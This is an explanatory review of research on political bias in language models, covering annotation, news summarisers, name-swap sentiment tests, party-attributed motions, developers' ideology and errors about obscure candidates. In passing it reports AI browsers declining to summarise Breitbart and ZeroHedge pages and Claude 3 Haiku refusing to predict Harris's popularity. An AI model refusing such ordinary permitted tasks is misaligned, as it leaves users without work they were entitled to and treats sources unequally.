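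The researchers don't recommend removing posts as a remedy. The underlying Polish RoBERTa may already associate some names with certain emotions, and related posts are easy to miss. Jarosław Kaczyński was the most mentioned politician, for instance, but posts about his twin brother Lech, a former president, stayed in the data. The researchers suggest checking results against a lexicon, a fixed list of words with emotional ratings. Lexicons are less accurate, but anyone can read and correct them.

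### Language models as annotators

Many researchers now use a language model for labelling. This avoids the opinions of a particular group of students but introduces the model's own tendencies. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six labelling tasks. Some avoided harmful labels and others applied them too freely, but when judging political stances, all three shifted strong judgements towards neutral. Ceron and colleagues' classifier made a similar error with left-leaning news articles.

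If labels softened both sides equally, a dataset would look less political than it is but would not favour either side. Labels can also change the comparison between parties. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared model labels with those of paid online workers for German TikTok comments. Under four labelling set-ups, the models labelled comments as anti-immigrant most often in discussions linked to the centre-right CDU/CSU (25% to 38%), ahead of those linked to the far-right AfD (22% to 30%). The workers' labels gave roughly the same rate for every party, between 19% and 26%. A study's conclusion about which party attracts the most hostile comments could therefore depend on who or what labelled them.

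Human and model labels seem to differ most where the political signal is weak. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), human and model labels of news articles on strongly partisan topics agreed on the direction of the link between an article's sentiment and its perceived ideology. In election coverage, labels from models without task-specific training showed a link that the human labels did not. Fine-tuning on human labels brought the models' results closer to the human result, which is an improvement only if the human labels are a good standard.

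### How a summariser learns an outlet's habits

A summariser is trained on long texts paired with short summaries. One widely used set, CNN/DailyMail, contains news from 2007 to 2015, and its target summaries are the highlights that the two outlets published with their articles. A highlight can be accurate and still favour one side through the writer's choices about which facts to keep, whom to name and whether to include a critic.

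Fine-tuning a model on news summaries trains it to reproduce editors' choices about what to include. Suppose that articles about tax cuts usually mention both economic growth and the budget deficit, and that editors with room for only one in the summary choose the deficit 70% of the time. The model would learn that proportion, but summarisers generally pick the most likely text, so nearly all its summaries could mention the deficit and leave out growth.

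Some of these habits belong to individual writers rather than to the outlet. In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) followed journalists who moved between American newspapers. They scored more than 9 million articles from 2013 to 2018 with a version of RoBERTa that they had trained to predict whether a Democratic or a Republican politician would share an article on Twitter. When journalists changed newspapers, the slant of their articles shifted almost at once by 77% of the gap between the old paper's average and the new one's, then stayed about level.

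The figure would be 100% if writers simply followed house style and 0% if they ignored it. The confidence interval excludes both. Journalists may also take their sources, specialist subjects and writing style with them, so the remaining 23% is not necessarily ideology. Errors in measuring the papers' preferences could also push the estimate below 100%. In the researchers' preferred model, journalists account for 10% of the variation in slant between articles and 14% of the variation between newspapers' averages.

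The result matters for any training set that sorts text by outlet. Among journalists who had changed outlets, one breakdown attributed 20% of the variation between articles to the outlet, 8% to the journalist, and 7% to the matching of like-minded journalists and outlets. Most of the rest is variation between articles by the same person at the same outlet, including errors in the slant scores, so an outlet's rating is a rough guide to any single article. Boxell and colleagues also estimate that a staff made up of equal thirds Democrats, Republicans and unaffiliated journalists would move the average article only 0.04 standard deviations to the right.

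### Trump and Biden in the same article

Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, tested whether summarisers treat politicians differently when the article is otherwise identical. They took 157,648 news articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced each politician's name with the other's, or with Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's, and compared the summaries before and after. One of the four summarisers, PreSumm, copies sentences from the article. The other three, PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet, write new sentences, and their developers had fine-tuned them on CNN/DailyMail.

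The three models that write new sentences named Trump less often than the other presidents in the same article. They also used the word "administration" less often with Trump's name, which makes his actions seem more personal and less like those of a government. Most of the models still linked Biden with the title "Vice President" in articles from 2021, when he was president. The summaries changed most when the article was mainly about the politician, as in coverage of impeachment, and least when it had a broader subject, such as Covid-19.

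The dates of the training data probably explain some of this. Biden was vice president for most of the period that CNN/DailyMail covers, and Trump had not yet held office. But nobody was writing about a "Biden administration" in those years either, so the dates don't fully explain the difference in the word "administration". Pretraining had also exposed the models to much other text. Zhou and Tan did not compare the summarisers with their versions from before fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show which stage produced the differences.

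A name in one summary is more direct evidence that the fine-tuning data affects the output. Given a Columbus Dispatch article about young immigrants, PEGASUS attributed opinions on immigration to Ruben Navarrette, whom the article never mentions. Navarrette was a CNN commentator during the years the training set covers. The model had evidently learned that CNN opinion summaries give a columnist's name followed by a view, and it supplied a name that often appeared in pieces on immigration.

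These differences don't make the summaries hostile to Trump, and Zhou and Tan explicitly reject that reading. Naming a politician less often is unflattering in an article about a success but helpful in one about a scandal. With so many articles, even tiny differences are highly statistically significant, and the paper's tables give each difference's direction and significance but not its size. Some differences may be reasonable, since an article about Biden's impeachment in 2020 would be false.

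### Before and after fine-tuning

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, compared models before and after fine-tuning, though for summaries of tweets rather than news. They had nine models from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families summarise sets of 20 political tweets, in which half, three quarters or one quarter leaned left. A classifier labelled every sentence of the summaries as left or right. A summary counted as fair if it had the same proportions of left and right as the tweets.

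The researchers fine-tuned the models in four ways on 2,214 groups of tweets about Covid-19 and elections, each with a human-written summary. Standard fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. The other three methods adjust far fewer, either those in small added layers (adapters), those in the last layer, or a set of added values that the model treats as extra input (a prefix). Their bias score works out as the left-leaning share of the tweets minus the left-leaning share of the summary. The table converts this score back into shares and averages them across the nine models.

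| Model | Tweets 50% left | Tweets 75% left | Tweets 25% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 55% | 72% | 51% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 71% | 80% | 64% |
| Adapters only | 63% | 74% | 53% |
| Last layer only | 64% | 77% | 60% |
| Prefix only | 68% | 75% | 63% |

Before fine-tuning, the models were close to fair except when most of the tweets leaned right. Standard fine-tuning moved the summaries to the left for all three mixtures, and the methods that adjust fewer parameters usually moved them less. This may be because these methods teach the model less, and many of the resulting summaries were worse. But the smaller BART model overstated the left by only 5 percentage points with adapters, compared with 26 with standard fine-tuning, and the measured quality of its summaries was almost the same.

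Adjusting fewer parameters did not always lead to less bias. For the smallest T5 model, adapters produced the largest bias of the four methods. When the researchers fine-tuned on Covid-19 or elections alone, the advantage of adjusting fewer parameters largely disappeared. They conclude that the variety of the training examples matters more when few parameters change.

It is less clear that the human-written summaries were slanted. Huang and colleagues did not measure the political balance of the fine-tuning data, and their classifier had no neutral option. Text from fine-tuned models reads more like a summary and less like a tweet. If the classifier tends to label bland sentences as left-leaning, part of the apparent shift could come from style. Running the classifier on politically neutral summaries would test this.

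### Summaries from current models

Most people now get summaries from general-purpose chat models, which are trained on far more than news highlights. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets and had GPT-5.2 rate the slant of the articles and the summaries.

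The summaries mostly reduced slant. Averaged over the three browsers, 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, and 95% of neutral articles received a neutral one. Accuracy was about the same for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The gap between left and right was widest in Edge, which reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones.

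The browsers also treated praise and criticism of the two parties differently.

| Article's stance | Number of articles | Summaries with a more neutral stance |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

An article that favours Republicans is much more likely to lose its tone in a summary than one that criticises them. But critical articles were five times as common, so the browsers softened criticism of Republicans in about 950 articles and praise in about 340. Overall, the summaries are therefore slightly less hostile to Republicans than the articles.

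Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the articles express their stances. A summary that keeps the facts and drops the adjectives would retain criticism made through reported events, such as a court case, but lose the praise in an opinion column. The difference could also come from the rater, GPT-5.2, which matched a human annotator on 82% of stances towards Republicans in a check of 100 texts. If it misses brief praise more often than brief criticism, the table would show the same gap. The audit also leaves out Breitbart, a right-wing news site, and the financial blog ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages, which is a bigger difference in treatment for those sites' readers than any change of tone.

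When a model summarises several articles together, it can also introduce slant through how much space it gives each source. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave 13 open models sets of articles about the same event from left, centre and right outlets. The models gave too little space to the centre and too much to the partisan sources, perhaps because partisan articles contain more distinctive claims. Medium-sized models were generally fairer than the largest ones. Instructions to be fair helped only some models, and no method the researchers tried reliably made the summaries match the articles' sentiment towards the people named in them.

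## What changes when only the politician's name changes

News articles about two politicians report different events, so a model that writes more coldly about one of them may only be reflecting those events. A name-swap test avoids this by changing only the name in a fixed text, as in the Trump-Biden swaps in news summaries and the audit of the Polish emotion model. At temperature zero, any change in the output must come from the name.

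Almost any name suggests a gender and a country, and a name the model recognises is also associated with a party, a career, scandals and fame. Swapping names measures the combined effect of all these associations. Whether that effect is a fault depends on the task. The name should hardly matter when a model judges the wording of a sentence, but a description of the person's life has to depend on it.

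### One sentence, 1,319 names

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences in six languages. Seven models labelled each sentence as positive, neutral or negative towards the politician, which produced 593,550 labels for each model in each language, or nearly 25 million in total. One sentence describes someone who "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". A reliable model should give it the same label whoever the politician is.

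The sentences came from European news outlets, with 150 for each sentiment. The researchers dropped sentences that would become false or absurd with another name, such as one that calls its subject the director of the International Monetary Fund. They chose politicians whom the news mentions often, and balanced them across countries and eight political categories. Seven categories run from the far left to the far right, and the eighth covers "big tent" parties, which hold a broad mix of views.

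To measure inconsistency, the researchers computed the entropy of the labels for each sentence,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of names that received a given label. If every name gets the same label, the entropy is 0. If half the names get "negative" and half get "neutral", it is 1 bit. A 90/10 split gives 0.47 bits, and an even split among all three labels gives the maximum, 1.58. A model's inconsistency in a language is its average entropy over the 450 sentences. It was above zero for all 42 combinations of model and language.

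Entropy doesn't show which side a model favours, because it would be the same if left-wing and right-wing politicians swapped sentiment labels. It also rises when labels vary for reasons unrelated to politics. For these reasons, the researchers averaged the sentiment for each political category as well. The models rated left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians more positively than those on the right and far right. The gaps were wider in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

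The ratings don't fall steadily from left to right. In English, French and Spanish, Llama 3 70B rated far-left politicians significantly lower than left-wing and centre-left ones, and about the same as the centre right. In Arabic, GPT-4o-mini rated the far right more warmly than the right. The published significance tests for GPT-4o-mini are identical to four decimal places in English and Chinese, almost certainly because of a copying error that left out the tests for one of those languages.

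The larger Llama and Qwen models had wider political gaps than the smaller ones, although larger models were generally more accurate at the task. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the implicit patterns in their training text. Aya Expanse 32B, from the Canadian company Cohere, also had clear gaps in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Its training relied heavily on text translated from languages such as English, which may have preserved the original text's associations.

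Adolf Hitler scored −0.81, Joseph Stalin −0.34, the French far-right leader Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23. The most positive scores were closer to zero: +0.14 for Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge who fought organised crime, and +0.12 for Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand. If the three labels count as −1, 0 and 1, Trump's score is equivalent to the label dropping one step in 23% of the sentences, or about 104 of the 450.

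The worked examples in the prompt may have widened the gap. Three of the nine were negative, one about Le Pen and two about Angela Merkel, Germany's former centre-right chancellor. Models pick up patterns from the examples in a prompt, so these could have led them to read right-wing names more negatively. The effect was probably weak, because Merkel also appeared in a positive example and the Spanish conservative Mariano Rajoy in a neutral one. Repeating the test with invented names in the examples would show whether the real names had any effect.

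### What invented names take away

In a control test, GPT-4 invented a name to match each politician's gender, year of birth and country. When these names replaced the real ones in the same sentences, most of the gap between political categories disappeared. The labels also became more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate.

The control shows that the gap depended mainly on the models recognising the politicians, rather than on the sentences or the mix of genders, ages and countries in each political camp. Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that political attributes are the primary source of the bias. The control does not support so specific a conclusion, because an invented name removes everything the model has learned about a person, including their crimes, achievements and fame as well as their politics. To test the effect of party alone, researchers could introduce an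 invented politician as a member of a real party.

Women's names still averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names still received lower scores. The effect of gender is too small to explain much of the political gap. Women make up about 25% of the politicians and 10% of those on the far right, so a difference of 0.04 between women and men would put the far right's average only 0.15 × 0.04 = 0.006 below the overall average.

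The low scores for Russian names could reflect a prejudice about nationality, but some of the invented names were not entirely neutral. Three of the ten lowest-scoring names began with "Vladimir", which a model may associate with Vladimir Putin. Another was Boris Gromov, also the name of a real Russian general and former regional governor. The researchers acknowledge that they should have checked the invented names for political associations.

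Anyone who uses a model to measure sentiment can also use the control as a remedy by replacing the politicians' names first, though this removes some context.

### Which party proposed the motion

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, tested how party names affect models' votes on parliamentary motions. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action and asked models to vote on it. Then they repeated the vote, attributing the motion to each party in that parliament in turn.

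The index for a party is the percentage of motions a model supports when the prompt attributes them to that party, minus the percentage it supports when the prompt names no party. If a model supports 60% of the motions with no party named and 45% when the prompt attributes them to one party, that party's index is −15.

Support fell most clearly for motions from parties on the right, including the Dutch PVV, Norway's Progress Party and Spain's PP and Vox. GPT-4o-mini became less supportive of right-wing parties' motions in all three countries. Increases in support were generally smaller and less closely tied to ideology. In some models, support changed for nearly every party in a country. DeepSeek 7B, for example, became less supportive of motions from almost all Spanish parties, while Llama 2 7B became more supportive across the board.

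Comparing each party with the average of the others would be more informative than comparing it with no party at all, because a shift shared by every party isn't specific to any of them. For example, if a model's support falls by 25 points for Vox and by an average of 10 points for the other parties, only the extra 15 points are specific to Vox. It's also unclear how the published charts relate to the index, because the formula lets gains and losses cancel out while the charts show them separately.

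A party's name can also indicate what a vague motion is for. A call to "review" asylum rules probably means something different from a far-right party than from a green one. Without party names, the models' votes agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the far right. A model that already favours left-wing policies might oppose the far-right party's motion because of its likely purpose, even without a separate bias against the party. Limiting the test to motions with only one plausible meaning would help separate these explanations.

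Some of the attributions are also implausible, such as a socialist motion from a far-right party, and a model may detect the mismatch. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) switched the country labels on rival accounts of historical events. This sometimes increased the models' bias, but in other cases the models detected an inconsistency.

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and small open models, so the size of these effects in current chatbots could be quite different.

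### Descriptions of 3,991 people

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politicians, activists, military officers, writers and other public figures. They changed only the name in the question, but the whole answer could change with it. They ran the study in late 2024, using the six official languages of the United Nations, or as many of them as each model supported. Nothing in the question indicated that anyone was looking for an opinion, so it resembled ordinary use.

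The same model then read its description in a new conversation and rated the writer's probable opinion of the person on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The researchers labelled the people with 61 ideological tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, averaged the scores for each tag, and subtracted the overall averages. The results therefore show which models portray a group more favourably than other models do, but not which models are neutral.

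The regional differences were broadly what many people would expect. Western models were relatively warm towards people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arab countries were relatively cold towards them. Chinese models were especially critical of China's opponents. Russian models were warmer towards people who favour Russia and, less predictably, towards both supporters and critics of the United States.

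The contrast was sharpest when both the developer's country and the language changed. In the study's 2024 preprint, the researchers compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

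Because each model judged its own descriptions, the scores depend on both how the model describes people and how it rates descriptions. Two models could write the same biography of an activist and give it different scores. If one panel of judges rated all the descriptions, the two effects could be separated.

### Whether the creators' ideology is the cause

Compared with an American developer, a Russian one probably trains on more Russian text, supports fewer languages and has to follow different laws. Its staff may also have different political views. Buyl and colleagues describe language and region as "closely intertwined" and find it hard to separate the possible causes.

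Averaging each model's scores across the languages it supports makes regions harder to compare. Suppose every model scores a group of activists 0.2 lower in Arabic than in any other language. A model that supports only Arabic and English would then score them 0.1 lower on average, while a model that supports all six languages would score them about 0.03 lower. The two developers would appear to differ even though their models behaved identically in each language. Comparing regions in one language at a time would avoid this problem.

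In the preprint, the researchers argue that the regional differences come partly from design choices, not only from the text available in each language. This is plausible, but design choices include the selection of training text. The researchers also didn't measure the creators' political views, and laws and commercial aims could lead a company to build a model whose answers don't reflect its staff's opinions.

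Differences between companies in the same country are better evidence of the developer's influence, because language varies less. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was warmer towards people with progressive values, and xAI's Grok towards those associated with national sovereignty. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini, a grouping that doesn't match any obvious account of the companies' politics. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that the models' views fit common perceptions of their creators' views. He added that the effects may be relatively small in isolation.

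Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested the developer's influence by swapping the names of countries. They wrote 79 scenarios about disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and filled them with 28 pairs of countries, in both orders. They asked seven base models, and the chat models built from them, which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably. Their main results come from the 31 scenarios where the two questions usually produced consistent answers.

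Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. The base model had no significant preference for or against China, while the chat model favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, the model moved towards its developer's side after post-training, which for the three Western companies meant away from China. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI.

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. The Qwen result is strong evidence that post-training can have a large effect, but the general claim rests on only seven pairs, six of which support it. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time. One of the six is also doubtful, because GLM's supposed base model may already have been trained on instructions. As with Rozado's questionnaires, the questions may not have revealed a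 leaning that the base models already had.

Other results also show only a loose link between a model's slant and its maker's country. Qwen was the only Chinese chat model that clearly favoured China in English. The chat model from the French company Mistral favoured France only in French. It was unfavourable to France in English, but that score is unreliable because the model put little probability on the permitted answers.

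The two studies also differ on Alibaba's Qwen models. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Buyl and colleagues found the 72-billion-parameter version comparatively favourable to the United States and Europe. In Bladon and Bent's test, the 7-billion-parameter version's answers favoured China most strongly against Japan, the United States and other Western-aligned countries. Model size, language or task could explain the difference. A model's descriptions of a country's politicians may be a poor guide to its answers about that country in a dispute.

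### Predicting how popular a politician is

Researchers can check models' answers to some questions in which only the politician's name changes. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared five opinion polls with predictions that researchers had collected from models almost daily during the 2024 American election campaign. The models had to predict what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris, and then do the same for Donald Trump.

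All nine models in the Harris comparison overestimated her popularity on average. The median prediction was about 60% favourable, roughly 10 to 15 percentage points above the polls, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted more than 80%. For Trump, the errors were usually between 5 and 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll. Internet access didn't reliably improve the predictions.

The question was about public opinion, so a high figure for Harris doesn't mean that the model preferred her. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned less about her standing as a candidate, because she entered the race only months before the election, while Trump had been prominent for a decade. Scarce information could explain why the errors were larger and the models' estimates varied more for Harris, but not why all the models erred in the same direction. That could result from training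 text that overrepresents her supporters, or from post-training that makes models less likely to call a politician unpopular, though the second explanation should apply to Trump as well.

The comparison is inexact because the prompt was about voters in an exit poll, while none of the five polls was an exit poll and three covered all adults. Some models also refused to answer, and the politician's name could affect whether they did. Claude 3 Haiku gave usable predictions for Trump but refused to give any for Harris.

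### Women's and men's names

A politician's name can convey gender as well as party. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) examined gender, using the names of 250,000 politicians in seven languages. The researchers put a gap next to each name, with no other text, and recorded the adjectives and verbs that models predicted for the gap. The models were older ones, such as RoBERTa.

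One of their measures was pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log [p(gender, word) / (p(gender) × p(word))],

which is zero if a word appears as often with one gender as its share of the names would suggest. Suppose women make up 20% of the names but account for 40% of the uses of "beautiful". With logarithms to base 2, the PMI of "beautiful" and women is then log₂(0.4/0.2) = 1.

The models linked women's names with words about appearance and marital status, such as "lovely" and "divorced", and men's names more often with words about beliefs or character, such as "fascist" and "bold". In English, the words for men were more often negative. In Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, the models described women less positively than men, and in Chinese there was no clear pattern.

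A warmer score does not necessarily mean better treatment. The researchers think the English result came partly from strongly positive words such as "beloved" and "marry", which may have little to do with a politician's work. The same caution applies to the slightly warmer readings that Elbouanani and colleagues found for invented women's names.

The researchers found no significant evidence that larger models were more biased by gender, and they reported the same result in the 2023 journal version. This is compatible with the stronger political gaps in larger Llama and Qwen models. Recognising a woman's name takes much less knowledge than recognising a particular politician, so a small model may learn the gender associations just as well. Many of the 250,000 politicians are also obscure, so the models may have had little information about them beyond their names.

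The men and women in the study differ in more than gender. Most fascist and Bolshevik politicians were men, so a model that links these words with men's names may partly reflect history. The researchers similarly note that the words may reflect how people perceive politicians in each language.

### Slanted coverage or accurate reporting

Swapping the politician's name in a sentence can measure a model's negative association with that name, but it doesn't show where the association came from. Suppose one politician took bribes, and newspapers reported it accurately. Another did nothing comparable, but hostile outlets criticised them for years. Both names appeared mostly in negative text, so the model learned to associate both with negativity, and each name makes it rate the same sentence as more negative by the same amount.

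Accurate history is enough to explain Hitler's and Stalin's scores. Le Pen's and Trump's are harder to interpret, because both have attracted unfavourable factual reports as well as hostile commentary. The average for a whole political camp is harder still. Accurate reporting alone could produce a gap if right-wing politicians had behaved worse on average, but people disagree about what counts as worse. For example, some voters consider a strict immigration policy cruel, while others consider it responsible.

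Researchers could run a narrower test by comparing politicians from different parties who were convicted of similar offences and received similar amounts of coverage. If a model still rated sentences about the right-wing politicians more negatively, their offences would probably not explain the difference. For models with open training data, researchers could also separate factual reports about each politician from commentary and check which better predicts the model's ratings.

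Slanted text can produce such an association. The two *CommunityLM* models, one trained on Democratic tweets and the other on Republican tweets, learned opposite descriptions of Anthony Fauci. The tweets covered the same months, so his conduct can't explain the difference. The experiment doesn't show how much of commercial models' less favourable treatment of right-wing politicians also comes from slanted text.

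The origin of a model's association with a politician matters less when the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence. If a model marks a neutral sentence as negative because the politician once took bribes, the label is wrong even though the bribery is real. In a biography, by contrast, leaving out the bribery to keep the tone even would make the description less accurate. A name can sometimes change the sentiment of a sentence, since praise for a dictator's love of freedom is probably ironic. Elbouanani and colleagues did not ask human readers to label the sentences with different names, so we don't know how often people would change their answers too.

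## Politicians who seldom appear in the training text

Name-swap studies mostly use politicians whom the news mentions often, so their results may not apply to less prominent ones. Audits of what models remember also use well-known people. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), for example, starts from the most-viewed biographies on English Wikipedia, and its 995 people include 123 from politics. Far more politicians are councillors, backbenchers or losing candidates than national figures, and their names may appear in the training text only a few times or never.

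### Who gets the coverage

Dufraisse, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Objective and Subjective Perspectives for Political News Understanding*, collected 457,000 French news articles published between 2016 and 2022 and matched the names in them to Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They found 520,000 mentions of politicians, 17% of them of women. Presidents and presidential candidates dominated. Among French politicians whose party the researchers could place on a left-right scale, the centre, which includes the governing party, received 34% of the mentions, the centre right 26%, the centre left 17%, the radical right 14% and the radical left 9%.

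Right-leaning politicians were mentioned more often than left-leaning ones, but in a more negative tone. Part of the difference in tone may come from the classifier that measured it, since the language models that Elbouanani and colleagues tested on the same task scored right-wing names more negatively.

Some sources never mention most politicians. *Quantifying Gender Biases Towards Politicians on Reddit* (2021) found that the comments it examined mentioned only 6.2% of the male politicians listed in Wikidata and 6.5% of the female ones. Women accounted for 16% of the comments, mainly because there were fewer of them in politics. *Uncovering Gender Bias in Media Coverage of Politicians with Machine Learning* (2020) found that women ministers received 2.5 times as many mentions as men in Irish newspapers from 1997 to 2011, after adjustment for time in office.

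In the US Congress, leaders and outspoken members get the most attention. Quorum, a software company, counted mentions of members during Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's first term and ranked her second, behind Speaker Nancy Pelosi. The average Democrat received 47% more mentions than the average Republican, though the gap may have been temporary because several Democratic senators had just run for president. The Journalist's Resource describes a study in which members with extreme views received more print coverage than moderates, and far-right Republicans received more than far-left Democrats. A model could therefore learn about a party mainly from its least typical members.

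Coverage also varies greatly by country. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the pretraining corpus of Olmo 2. France had 211.5 million and Brazil 67.3 million, although Brazil has about three times as many people. These counts cover only the names of countries, but a corpus that rarely mentions a country probably contains little about its politicians.

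Even members of a large national parliament can have sparse records. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) reports that Wikidata names a spouse for 6.1% of the speakers and gives a Nazi party membership number for 8.0%. When few facts about people are recorded, the interests of whoever compiled the records can strongly affect how they are portrayed.

### What models know about rarely mentioned people

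*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) linked a model's accuracy on a fact to how often the fact appears in its training text. For each quiz question, the researchers counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

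Rare facts might just be harder, so the researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those with few. This is good evidence that the documents matter. Using a different corpus may not help much, because the four large collections they compared had very similar numbers of relevant documents for the same questions, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.97.

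Model size matters too. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The two quantities explained 60% of the variation across 16 models. Their simpler straight-line fits give a gain of about 0.22 for a tenfold larger Llama model and 0.08 for ten times as many works on a topic. On those figures, a tenfold larger model makes up for a topic having roughly 600 times less literature. Whether this applies to politicians is uncertain, since S only approximates the training text and a citation is a very different thing to recall from a voting record.

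A model that lacks a fact may invent one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that for arbitrary facts, a base model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A councillor's birthday is arbitrary because nothing else about her predicts it, but a model can guess her position on taxes from her party. When it is wrong about her politics, it may therefore be attributing to her the views her party is known for.

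Fame can also affect comparisons. Chan and colleagues trained small models on questions such as which of two countries is larger, and early in training the models tended to pick the name they had seen more often. Evening out the number of mentions weakened this tendency, so the uneven counts were a cause. Models trained on ordinary, uneven text were still more accurate late in training if the right answer was the more common name. A model that compares an incumbent with a challenger might have a similar bias, although this experiment did not test political judgements.

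Adding a little text later may not solve the problem. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models given further pretraining learned little or nothing about rarely mentioned entities, and soon lost even what they had learned about common ones.

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) found less of a problem. It examined facts that GPT-4.1 had produced about an initial set of subjects, then about the people and things named in those facts, and so on. About 75% of the facts were accurate, and the model's statements remained consistent for subjects many steps from the initial set. But the number of steps is a poor measure of obscurity, and the method reaches only subjects that the model can already name.

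### Questions about local candidates and small parties

People ask chatbots about little-known candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles psychotherapist who used ChatGPT to choose among candidates for mayor and several other offices.

AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes the largest test of such questions, with 598,717 answers from four models about three German state elections in 2024. About 14% of GPT-4o's answers were inaccurate, as were about 30% of GPT-3.5's and 45% to 60% of Gemini's. The models repeatedly made overconfident guesses from limited information, especially about some candidates and the new party Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht. They invented names for the party, merged candidates with other people of the same name, and made up scandals.

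Newer chatbots still make such mistakes. Local Government Lawyer reports that the think tank Demos tested five AI services before the 2026 Scottish election and found that their answers included an invented candidate and invented scandals over expenses and nepotism. The test took place on a single day, so it doesn't show how common these errors are.

BBC Wales tested six chatbots before the 2026 Welsh election, as Summer reports in *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*. Gemini's list of likely candidates included a politician who had died in 2025, and several chatbots left out some or all of the candidates of one or more parties. Such omissions could disadvantage a party even if the rest of the answer were neutral. But the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* found that ChatGPT and Perplexity both named the correct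 candidates for one Welsh constituency.

Because the training text is private, none of these audits could compare the number of errors about a candidate with how often the candidate appears in it. Web search makes the effect of the training text even harder to isolate. States United studied nearly 1,000 answers about elections in six American states and found that Wikipedia was the dominant source for questions about candidates. A candidate without a Wikipedia article may therefore be at a disadvantage regardless of what the model learned in training.

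Studies of voting advice give mixed evidence on whether chatbots neglect small parties. The Dutch data protection authority reported in *AP warns: chatbots give biased voting advice* (2025) that four chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases. These were the two largest parties in the outgoing parliament, which fits the idea that chatbots favour prominent names. But the University of Copenhagen reported in *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) that some models never put Denmark's long-established Conservatives or Venstre first, and recommended the smaller Red–Green Alliance disproportionately often.

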